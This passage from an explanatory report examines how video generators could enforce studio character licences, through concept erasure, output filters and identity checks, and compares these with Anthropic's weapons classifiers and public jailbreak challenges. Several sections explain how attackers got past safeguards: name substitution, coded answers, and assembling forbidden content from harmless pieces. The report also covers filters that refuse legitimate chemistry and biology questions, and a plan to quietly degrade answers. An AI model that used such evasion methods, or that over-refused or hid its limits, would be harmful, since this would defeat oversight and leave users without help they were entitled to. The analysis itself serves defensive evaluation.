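γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

ε is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the erased subject still appears. κ is the share of the subject's region in the model's internal representation that other subjects also occupy. L measures how sharply the pictures respond to changes in that representation, and γ is the average change erasure causes in the other subjects. If nothing overlaps, κ is 0 and the formula allows γ to be 0. If κ is 0.8 and erasure is perfect (ε = 0), γ is at least 0.8 / L.

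The experiments fit this pattern. STEREO's preservation score was 32 for castles, which had an estimated overlap of 0.27, and 2 for dogs, which had an estimated overlap of 0.89. The team tested only ordinary objects, so there is no equivalent figure for Mickey Mouse. But he looks a lot like Minnie and somewhat like other cartoon mice, so a developer who blocks him should expect some damage to the model's ability to generate them.

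Tests on video show a similar drawback. Xu and colleagues intervened during generation without changing the model's weights. Their method finds the words in a prompt that point to the target, adjusts the numerical representations of those words, and steers each denoising step away from the target. They tested it mainly on AnimateDiff, an open video model, and judged the results with automatic detectors.

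| Erased subject | Detection of the erased subject, before and after | Detection of other subjects of the same kind, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 77.4% → 3.5% | 71.8% → 60.1% |
| Celebrities | 59.6% → 5.0% | 63.3% → 48.3% |
| Artistic styles | 93.0% → 55.0% | 90.0% → 85.2% |

Celebrities are the closest of these to licensed characters. Removing one celebrity nearly always worked, but the detector then recognised other celebrities about a quarter less often. The method also took 1.4 times as long as ordinary generation, although the team says running some calculations in parallel removes the delay.

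*T2VUnlearning* (2025) describes a method that erased one of five public figures from video models and was meant to preserve the other four. In one model, HunyuanVideo, those four faces stayed almost unchanged. Each test video had 17 frames, which is less than a second at 24 frames per second. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) found that the same method often reduced picture quality when erasing objects. According to *FADE* (2026), earlier video studies tested only one target or one unsafe category at a time, so they are a weak guide to what happens when a developer erases hundreds of characters.

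Erasure doesn't help with a character that the developer has paid to show. A developer could still erase characters it has no licence for, which would help with the rule against mixing studios' characters. The developer could also erase licensed characters when an agreement ends, as Disney's agreement with OpenAI would have ended after three years.

A method that works during generation, like VideoEraser, could enforce a licence limit more directly. The developer could remove whisky from requests that include the licensed mouse and leave all other requests unchanged. This would work only if the identity check found the mouse. Xu and colleagues did not test this kind of selective removal. They found that their method works better on concrete subjects than on broad ones such as violence, for which the score fell only from 75.7% to 42.7%. It would therefore probably be better at removing a bottle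 than at removing "glamorising alcohol".

### Removing an action

Studios also forbid acts, which are harder to erase than objects. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, tried to stop a video model from showing six actions, including kicking, biting and slapping. They first adapted a standard image method that retrains the weights. Although the training error fell by about 97%, a video-recognition model detected the action less strongly in only three of the six cases. Slapping and punching became slightly more recognisable.

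Liu and Zhang's own method does not change the model's weights. At each denoising step, it estimates how much the action word contributes to the prediction, finds the part of the picture where that contribution is concentrated, and subtracts it there. On the same six actions, it reduced the recognition score by 0.99 on average, compared with 0.23 for the retrained weights. Most of that reduction came from slapping and biting. The scores for kicking and headbutting changed little, and the score for punching did not change. Liu and Zhang report that their method also outperformed the alternatives on a set of 20 actions.

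In another test, disturbing the part of the model that tracks time made the videos almost still, removing camera movement and background motion along with the action. A studio therefore couldn't use this method to let Darth Vader walk but stop him from strangling anyone.

### Erasing a combination

The research closest to enforcing a licence limit stops a model from generating a combination of subjects while trying to preserve its ability to generate each one. Nie and colleagues' main example is underage drinking. Children and wine are both acceptable in a picture, but a child drinking wine is not. Similarly, the licensed mouse and the whisky are each acceptable, but not together.

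One method starts with two language models. The first lists other ways to express the forbidden theme, such as "boys drink beer" for "kids drink wine", and the second checks the list for mistakes. The method then retrains the image model to move its predictions for "kids drink wine" away from the original ones while keeping its predictions for "kids" and "wine" close to them. It does this only for the early denoising steps, which determine what is in the picture. Retraining on later steps, which add detail, worked much less well.

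In one experiment the team erased pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch style, then checked whether the model could still draw cats in other styles and sketches of other things. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the object in 98.8% of pictures. After erasure, it recognised the object in 93.7% of pictures of the erased object in other styles with the new method, and in 47.5% to 91.6% with five older methods. In pictures of other objects in the erased style, the style was recognised 92.2% of the time with the new method and 41.1% to 89.7% of the time with the older ones.

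They also tested ten harmful themes, including smoking while pregnant and weapons in schools. For each theme, they erased one combination and had people judge 495 pictures made from 99 other combinations on the same theme. The new method left fewer harmful pictures than the older methods on all ten themes. This matters for a studio because users will find many ways to ask for a drunk mouse.

Nie and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old image model, and did not test video. Their method could also be hard to scale. A licence with 250 characters and 40 forbidden scenes for each has 10,000 combinations to block, and the developer would have to retrain the model whenever a studio changed its list. Grouping characters with the same rules would reduce the number, but Deadpool and Cinderella would need separate groups.

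Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Concepts to Interactions*, have since applied a related idea to video. Their example is a knife, which is fine in a kitchen and not in an attack. Their method keeps the original model unchanged and adds a small network that works during generation:

1. It groups the words of the prompt into units, such as "chef", "knife" and "vegetables".
2. At selected denoising steps, it measures which areas of the unfinished picture each unit affects. Units that affect the same area get a stronger link.
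3. The added network gives each link a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly to suppress it. The team trained it on pairs of prompts with the same people and objects but a safe action in one and a harmful action in the other.
4. If the highest scores pass a threshold, the method weakens those links and the units they join. Otherwise it leaves the generation alone.

On an image model, the full method, which also checks the unfinished picture, allowed violence in 34.8% of tests, compared with 52.4% for a version that checked only the text. The team also ran the full method on two open video models and counted the share of frames that showed nudity or gore. The table shows the results for ordinary test prompts.

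| Model and content | No control | Best earlier method | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora, nudity | 58.3% | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Open-Sora, gore | 61.4% | 27.6% | 24.9% |
| Wan2.2, nudity | 59.5% | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Wan2.2, gore | 66.4% | 50.5% | 26.0% |

Picture quality barely suffered, and the score for keeping the main subject consistent between frames fell by less than one point. But about a quarter of the frames made from gore prompts still showed gore, far too many for a studio.

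The video tests cover nudity and gore for any subject, but none of them combines a named character with a scene that is acceptable for others. A developer could test whether the method blocks the mouse drinking whisky while still allowing the mouse drinking lemonade and a man drinking whisky. Uploaded pictures would be harder to handle, because the method builds its links from the words of the prompt. If a user uploads a picture of the mouse and types "this figure drinks whisky", the words don't identify the mouse.

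### Checking the finished clip

An output filter based on a vision-language model doesn't need retraining when a studio changes its list. The filter samples frames from the clip and transcribes the speech. It then gives the model the frames in order, the transcript and the written rules, and asks which rule, if any, the clip breaks. A separate program has to compare voices.

The sampling rate limits what the model can find. If the filter takes one frame every *s* seconds, a forbidden act lasting *d* seconds, where *d* is shorter than *s*, has a *d* ÷ *s* chance of appearing in a sampled frame. At one frame a second, a sip of whisky lasting a quarter of a second has a 25% chance. Sampling four frames a second would always capture the sip, but a fifteen-second clip would then produce 60 frames. The classifier that Song and colleagues built would take about ten seconds to check them one after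 another.

Checking more frames doesn't help if the filter classifies each one separately. A clip of the cartoon mouse throwing a packet of cigarettes into a bin contains the same frames when played in reverse, but a studio might welcome the original and forbid the reversed version. A filter that ignores frame order has to give both the same answer, so it would get one wrong however well it recognises images.

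The published error rates are a poor guide to scenes like this. OpenAI scored Sora's output filters on broad categories and did not separate out clips that depend on the order of events. Gong and colleagues counted unsafe frames, so their measure would miss a forbidden story made of acceptable frames. A studio could ask a developer for a set of paired clips, including some reversed ones, and count a pair as correct only if the filter gets both right. Song and colleagues scored their still images in a similar way.

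The identity check is also weak. Hoag and colleagues compared fourteen vision-language models on 14,809 images, 6,885 of which people had labelled as containing a particular character, celebrity or logo, and chose the best model as their detector. Its accuracy was 67.7% and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.3%. Together with the label counts, these figures imply a recall of about 86% and a false-positive rate of about 48%.

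The true false-positive rate may be lower than the measured rate, because the labels recorded whether an image contained one particular subject, while the models had to look for any protected subject. If a search for Batman returned a picture of the Joker, the image would be labelled "no" and a model that answered "yes" would be marked wrong. The models also had no list of subjects to look for, which made their task harder than a licensed developer's. A developer with 250 licensed characters could give the model their names and reference pictures.

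When the best model correctly found a subject, it also gave the right name 89.6% of the time. A licence filter that mistook Cinderella for another blonde princess would apply the wrong character's rules. Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family, but the gains shrank as the models grew.

*Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) describes an early benchmark of 500 generated videos, half of them based on reference pictures of 50 copyrighted subjects. A video model made the other half from text alone, covering 50 different subjects, and the paper labels these videos free of copyrighted material. Some of those labels may be wrong, since a video model can reproduce material from its training data without a reference picture. The two halves also come from different generators, so a detector could score well by recognising the generator's style. A better test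 would use the same generator for both halves.

### Similarity judges and risk scores

An identity check has to decide how much resemblance to a controlled character is too much. *InGuard* tests this with some deliberately difficult harmless prompts, which ask for related characters, such as SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star, or for lookalikes, such as a round blue robot animal without ears that resembles Doraemon. A filter that blocks these prompts is reacting to a resemblance that the benchmark's rules allow. A studio might well set a different limit, and would then need to supply its own examples.

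*CopyJudge* (2025) describes an automated judge that scores each image for infringement, and a method that uses the judge to lower that score while keeping what the user asked for. For prompts with and without direct copyright information, the team compared its method with an earlier one, which asks a vision-language model which protected work an image resembles and adds that work to the negative prompt. Like an identity check, the earlier method could fail when the model doesn't recognise a character.

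Commercial tools offer film-makers something similar. In *Can an AI Copyright Risk Detector Protect Artists and Studios?*, Cheng (2026) describes CopySight, a start-up whose software scans pictures and videos for faces, logos and other material and produces a "Copy Score". The company hopes the score will become an industry standard, somewhat like a credit score. Cheng tried the software on a picture of an armoured space knight, made with Google's Gemini, that resembles the Mandalorian from *Star Wars*.

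A single score suits a film studio checking whether an AI-made shot accidentally copies somebody else's character. It is less suited to enforcing a licence limit, because a clip with a licensed Darth Vader should score high whether he is flying a spaceship or smoking, since he is recognisable in both. A developer could still use the score to look for other companies' characters in the same clip.

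A similarity score is also not a legal judgement. Hoag and colleagues warn against reading their results as an assessment of legal risk, and He and colleagues say that courts decide infringement case by case. A studio and a developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by defining a recognisable character in the licence, with example pictures that do and don't qualify. They would then need to know the tool's recall and false-positive rate on those examples, since a score of 70 means little without those rates.

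### Determined users

Most of the results so far come from prompts that weren't designed to defeat the control. Researchers who build erasure methods also test them against adversarial prompts, usually for sexual or violent content, and the methods perform much worse.

On an image model, Gong and colleagues' method allowed nudity in 3.2% of tests with a standard set of risky prompts, and in 17.4% and 31.1% of tests with two sets adapted to defeat the method being tested. EraseAnything, an earlier method that alters the model, allowed nudity in 7.5% of the standard tests and in 21.8% and 40.4% of the adapted ones. Violence was harder to stop, and Gong and colleagues' method allowed it in 34.8% of the standard tests and in 47.2% and 58.0% of the adapted ones.

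Xu and colleagues found a similar weakness with video. Across seven tests with hostile prompts for sexual content, the unprotected model produced the forbidden material about 77% of the time on average, and their defence reduced this to about 25%. A user who can try repeatedly would still probably succeed within a few attempts.

These tests may overstate the risk to a commercial service, because they examine one control alone and a service can combine several. But they may understate what inventive users can do, because each set of prompts is fixed, as in OpenAI's tests of Sora. Hostile prompts for nudity may also work differently from hostile prompts for a character in a forbidden scene.

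In Wang and colleagues' tests, STEREO was the erasure method that best resisted indirect prompts, but it also did a lot of damage to related subjects. A studio comparing developers should therefore ask for three figures from the same version of the service: the failure rate on ordinary prompts, the failure rate on hostile prompts written after the developer finished its filters, and the share of harmless prompts refused. A developer that supplies only the first figure could report a 3% failure rate for a control that fails on 31% of hostile prompts.

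## Filters for dangerous content, and the theory of filtering

Most published tests of character blocking are small experiments on image models. Filters against dangerous information are better documented. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, has published the design of its filters, a sample of the written rules behind them and the results of paying people to break them. The filters deal with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic, like a developer with a brand appendix, had to turn a written list into a check that works on millions of requests without refusing too many harmless ones.

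### From a written policy to a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a method that starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. It has four main steps:

1. A helpful-only model, like the one OpenAI used to test Sora's filters, writes requests covering every entry on the list, and then answers them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped into the examples.
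3. The team multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
4. The team trains two classifiers on the results, along with a large pool of harmless conversations. One checks the user's request and the other checks the model's answer.

Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so the output classifier has to check each answer before it is finished. After each word fragment, it estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and it stops the model if the estimate passes a threshold. In 1.17% of the team's test attacks, the classifier stopped the answer only after some harmful detail had appeared. A video generator can avoid this by holding back a clip until the filter has checked all of it.

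When the policy changes, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without collecting and labelling real cases. A studio that adds a rule to its appendix would want its filter updated the same way. Training examples for a video filter would be more expensive, because each one is a clip, and the developer would need a generator that reliably produces the forbidden scene.

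### Paying people to break it

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a subject. The team estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

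The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so nobody could have used it as a product.

The team then built a version that needed less computing and had a narrower policy, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of these succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. They increased the computing required by 23.7%.

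The filters made many more mistakes on harmless requests close to the forbidden subject. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of a set of standard chemistry exam questions and 26% of a set of graduate-level ones. They also blocked an extra 3.4% of real users' chemistry conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so they attribute much of the problem to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. The improved method also made more mistakes under a broader policy, wrongly refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic when the list covered the other weapon types as well.

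In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the narrower version for a week. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours, and had to get answers to eight questions in turn. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four $55,000 in total. One successful trick was to replace the name of a dangerous chemical with a harmless word. Similarly, a description that left out the name got past Sora's block on *American Dad*.

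The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in a real service it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them. But the participants had only a week and a modest prize.

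### Cheaper filters that see both sides

The first generation used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer, and attackers exploited this separation. An answer about "food flavourings" looks harmless unless the classifier can also see that the user's request made the term a code name for certain chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It worked better but cost 50% more to run.

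They then reduced the computation needed by using a cascade, in which a light check reads every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a heavier check. In the final version, the light check is a probe, a small formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. The probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second check. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers similar work on Google's models, traces the idea of a cascade to a 2001 program for finding objects in pictures. A video service could use its identity check as the light stage and run the heavier context check only on clips that seem to show a licensed character.

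The team paid people to attack each version and counted high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Share of real traffic refused | Cost of the filter, relative to the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
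| Cascade of two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost savings are large and clear. The security gain from the last step is less certain, because the final version faced far fewer attempts. If it had been as weak as the first version, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between versions.

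Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original filters, based on the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025. The drop is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own copy of the older design.

Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version. Experts outside the reward programme did find some for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort, although the programme had found none that matched an unprotected model's detail on every question. OpenAI used its own list of testers for Sora's published scores, and a studio that relies on such a list could be misled in the same way.

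### The policy beside a brand appendix

Sharma and colleagues printed their chemical-weapons policy in full. The table sets it beside the reported contents of Disney's appendix.

| | Chemical-weapons policy | Disney's brand appendix, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects or restricts | Chemicals on the control lists of an international treaty | More than 200 characters |
| What it forbids | Obtaining, making, preparing or deploying them, and evading the controls on them | Sex, drugs, alcohol, other companies' characters and other uses |
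| Does the list vary? | Hardly, since the main list applies alike to every chemical on the strictest schedule | Probably, if Deadpool and Cinderella are to have different rules |
| Examples of permitted uses | Several dozen | None reported |
| Who can change it | The developer alone | Presumably both companies |

Most of the chemical policy works like a licence limit, because a request breaks it only if it involves both a listed chemical and a listed activity. A user may ask how factories scale up production, or what a listed chemical is, but not how to scale up production of that chemical. The filter therefore has to detect both the chemical and the activity, and it does so fairly well when the list of chemicals is fixed and the activities are specific. "Purifying" a substance, for example, is less open to interpretation than "glamorising" alcohol.

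A studio could easily copy the policy's practice of giving examples of permitted uses, which are of three kinds. Some are harmless requests about chemistry, such as questions about cooking or batteries. Others are harmful requests that belong to another filter, such as how to counterfeit money. The rest have nothing to do with chemistry, though a few reuse words from the forbidden list, such as a question about scaling up production on a farm. Including the permitted examples improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. According to the team, defining what to allow lets a classifier be stricter about everything else before it reaches the limit on wrongful refusals.

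For the cartoon mouse, the equivalents would be clips of him drinking lemonade, of a bar fight with no licensed character in it, and of him unwrapping a bar of chocolate. If a brand appendix lists only prohibited uses, the developer has to guess which other clips the studio would allow, and a developer who fears losing the licence will probably block too many.

### When ordinary users want the forbidden subject

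A low refusal rate across all traffic depends partly on few people asking about nerve agents. Biology is a harder test, because patients, students and doctors ask about it constantly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that caught almost every biology question. The filter sent each one to an older, weaker model, an arrangement that Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's tests had found that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker help unavailable elsewhere.

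Much useful biology looks dangerous in isolation. Developing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. This also makes it easier to disguise a dangerous request as ordinary research.

Users complained, and in August Anthropic rewrote the constitution behind the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. Neither percentage measures how many dangerous requests get through. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

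Fixing one weakness in a filter can make it worse in other ways. After researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for about three weeks. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% figure covers only a technique Anthropic already knew about, so, like a blocked "Animal Crossing" prompt, it is little evidence of recall.

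Fallbacks may suit a video generator better than refusals. If a user requests the licensed mouse in a bar, the generator could show an ordinary, unlicensed mouse instead, so the user still gets a clip without the studio's character. The generator should tell the user about the swap, though. Anthropic had planned to reduce Claude's helpfulness on requests about building advanced language models without telling the user, but after an outcry it apologised and made the limit visible (Willison, 2026, citing Wired). Users can't dispute a limit they don't know about, so a developer that hides its interventions loses complaints that would show where the filter is wrong.

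### What the theorems prove

Two groups of computer scientists have argued that filters have limits that no amount of training can remove. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes three arguments about checks on a language model's inputs and outputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves theorems about prompt filters and output filters. These theorems depend on time-lock puzzles, which seal a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. Cryptographers think such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

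| Argument | Claim | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhov: programs | No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether its behaviour is permitted | Programs run on idealised computers with unlimited memory | Filters that are right about most programs, or that refuse any program they can't judge |
| Glukhov: coded answers | A check on the answer alone must allow everything or forbid everything | The model can put its answer into any reversible code, and the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read | Checks that read the request together with the answer |
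| Glukhov: assembly | A user can build a forbidden whole from permitted pieces | The user knows which pieces to ask for and how they fit, and asks for them separately | Monitoring accounts and restricting who has access |
| Ball: prompts | For some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter can't see inside the model | Models without this property, and filters as powerful as the model |
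| Ball: answers | For every model there is a similar one, and a standard of harm, for which no efficient output filter works | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm is hard to judge from the answer | Subjects where a reader or viewer can recognise the harm |

The first argument applies Rice's theorem, a classic result that no filter can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A filter can still be right about nearly all the programs that people actually submit. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem stays hard in practice. The theorem matters little to a studio, though, because a finished video isn't a program. It has a fixed number of frames, and a person can watch it to the end.

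The second argument relies on the possibility that any innocent text might be a forbidden one in a code known only to the user. It doesn't cover a filter that also reads the request, a limit acknowledged in the paper. An exchange classifier is such a filter. Elaborate disguises also make the model perform worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions dropped from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Because the two results differed so much, the team worried that attackers may find a disguise that reduces performance less. For a studio, a scrambled clip does no harm until somebody unscrambles it, which takes the user some work.

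The third argument applies to video almost unchanged. A user can generate the mouse raising a glass of apple juice, add a whisky label in an ordinary editing program and post the result. Every request was harmless, so no check inside the generator could have caught it, and refusing every clip in which the mouse holds a glass would be unreasonable. A licence can handle this better than a filter can, by making the developer responsible for what its generator produces and leaving users' later edits to takedown requests. Relatedly, Glukhov and colleagues want developers to treat filtering as a security problem, with tools such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than expect a classifier to solve it.

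Anthropic already restricts access alongside its filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 is the filtered version for the general public. Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to selected organisations, such as those that defend critical infrastructure. Disney made a similar choice when it had Adobe build models for its own staff.

Ball and colleagues argue that a filter has to use less computing power than the model it protects, because otherwise the developer might as well use the filter as the model. The model can therefore put more computation into understanding a request than the filter can. Their first theorem proves that models exist for which this imbalance defeats the filter. They admit that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but they point out that weaknesses in cryptography that looked contrived have led to real thefts, including one of more than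 $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it doesn't show how often real models will have the weakness.

The theorem probably doesn't fit current video generators well, since they don't normally carry out long calculations hidden in the prompt. It fits better when a service first passes the request to a reasoning language model, as some image generators now do. The group also proves that letting a filter rewrite prompts doesn't remove the difficulty in general. That result concerns models built to respond to hidden marks that survive the rewriting, so it doesn't contradict the experiments in which rewriting reduced the number of recognisable characters.

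Their theorem about answers matters least for licensed characters. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, and their concern is with cases such as a business plan whose damage would appear only later. A bottle of whisky in the mouse's hand is obvious. Disagreement over whether a parody "promotes" tobacco is a real problem, but it comes from the wording of the rule, and more computing power wouldn't settle it.

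None of the five arguments gives a failure rate, so all of them are consistent with a filter that stops 95% of attacks and with one that stops 99.9%. They rule out a guarantee that covers every possible request, which makes them most relevant to a contract that allows no failures. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot be enough. This is consistent with Anthropic's newest design, whose probe reads the model's internal numbers. The theorem's assumptions therefore do not cover that design, but that does not prove it is safe.

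### One leaked clip and one leaked recipe

Licensed characters are in some respects harder to filter than weapons content, even though the stakes are lower. A filter good enough for weapons may therefore not be good enough for cartoons. A clip of Mickey Mouse drinking whisky embarrasses Disney, and platforms can remove most copies, whereas nobody can make a person forget instructions for making a weapon.

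Sharma and colleagues argue that an amateur needs detailed and reliable help with most of the steps in a long process, so a single answer that gets past the filters isn't necessarily a disaster. In their simple model, a project has 50 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time with full help, which gives about an 8% chance of completing all 50. Their best tester's results suggest that an attacker facing the filters would get full help on 60% of the steps and partial help, with a 50% chance of success, on the rest. The average step then succeeds 77% of the time, and the chance of completing all 50 drops to about two in a million.

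The team calls the model illustrative. Real steps aren't independent, and a person who fails at one can ask again. An expert who lacks only one piece of information would gain far more from a single answer than the model implies. Still, the reasoning explains why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks and can tolerate some leaks. A studio can't rely on probabilities multiplying across steps, because one clip is enough to break a licence limit.

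Wrongful refusals are also more acceptable in a filter for dangerous content than in one for licensed characters. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. A filter that refuses 0.05% of traffic turns away 50 of those 100,000 requests, so at least 49 of the refusals are mistakes. Most people would accept 49 mistakes to stop one real attempt. They would be less patient with a cartoon filter whose precision was 2%, and the users it annoyed could go to another generator.

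Ordinary requests for a licensed character will also come much closer to what the licence forbids than the average Claude user's requests come to chemical weapons. Fans of *Pirates of the Caribbean* will ask for scenes with rum, and fans of Darth Vader will ask for scenes in which he strangles someone. A studio should therefore expect a wrongful refusal rate closer to the 26% for graduate chemistry questions than to the 0.05% for all traffic. The actual rate would depend on the rules, and a short list of plain prohibitions could produce far fewer wrongful refusals. Fable 5's trouble with biology suggests that weapons filters have low wrongful refusal rates only while ordinary users have little interest in the subject.

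Failures involving characters are easier to learn about because they tend to become public, as Darth Vader's swearing in Fortnite did. Someone who extracts dangerous instructions has good reason to keep quiet, so Anthropic has to pay people to find weaknesses and report them. A developer of a character generator could pay testers and also study public failures, and would probably learn more per dollar from the failures.

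### Models that anyone can download

All of these filters run on the developer's computers. But some developers release a model's weights, so anyone can copy the model and run it privately. Prompt and output filters are separate programs, so the person running the copy can leave them out. A user could also run the original open video models without the small network that Gong and colleagues added to them.

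Erasing a subject from a model or leaving it out of the training data affects the weights themselves, so any copy of the weights includes the change. This makes both methods more useful here than they were for a hosted service. Sharma and colleagues consider neither a substitute for classifiers, because erasure often leaves some of the knowledge behind and a developer can't easily revise its training data when the policy changes.

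Users can also modify an open model after its release. Pictures of Elsa are easy to find, so anyone could use them to train an add-on like the ones in the Ultraman cases and make a model generate her again. Detailed weapons information is much harder to find, so leaving it out of the training data probably gives more lasting protection than leaving out a cartoon character.

A licence limit makes little sense for a model that users can download. The developer can promise a studio that the version it releases will refuse to show the mouse with whisky, but it can't keep that promise after the first download. It also can't update the filter, suspend an account or count the failures. A studio that wants its list enforced therefore has to license its characters to a service that the developer runs, and rely on copyright claims against the platforms that host the add-ons and the clips.
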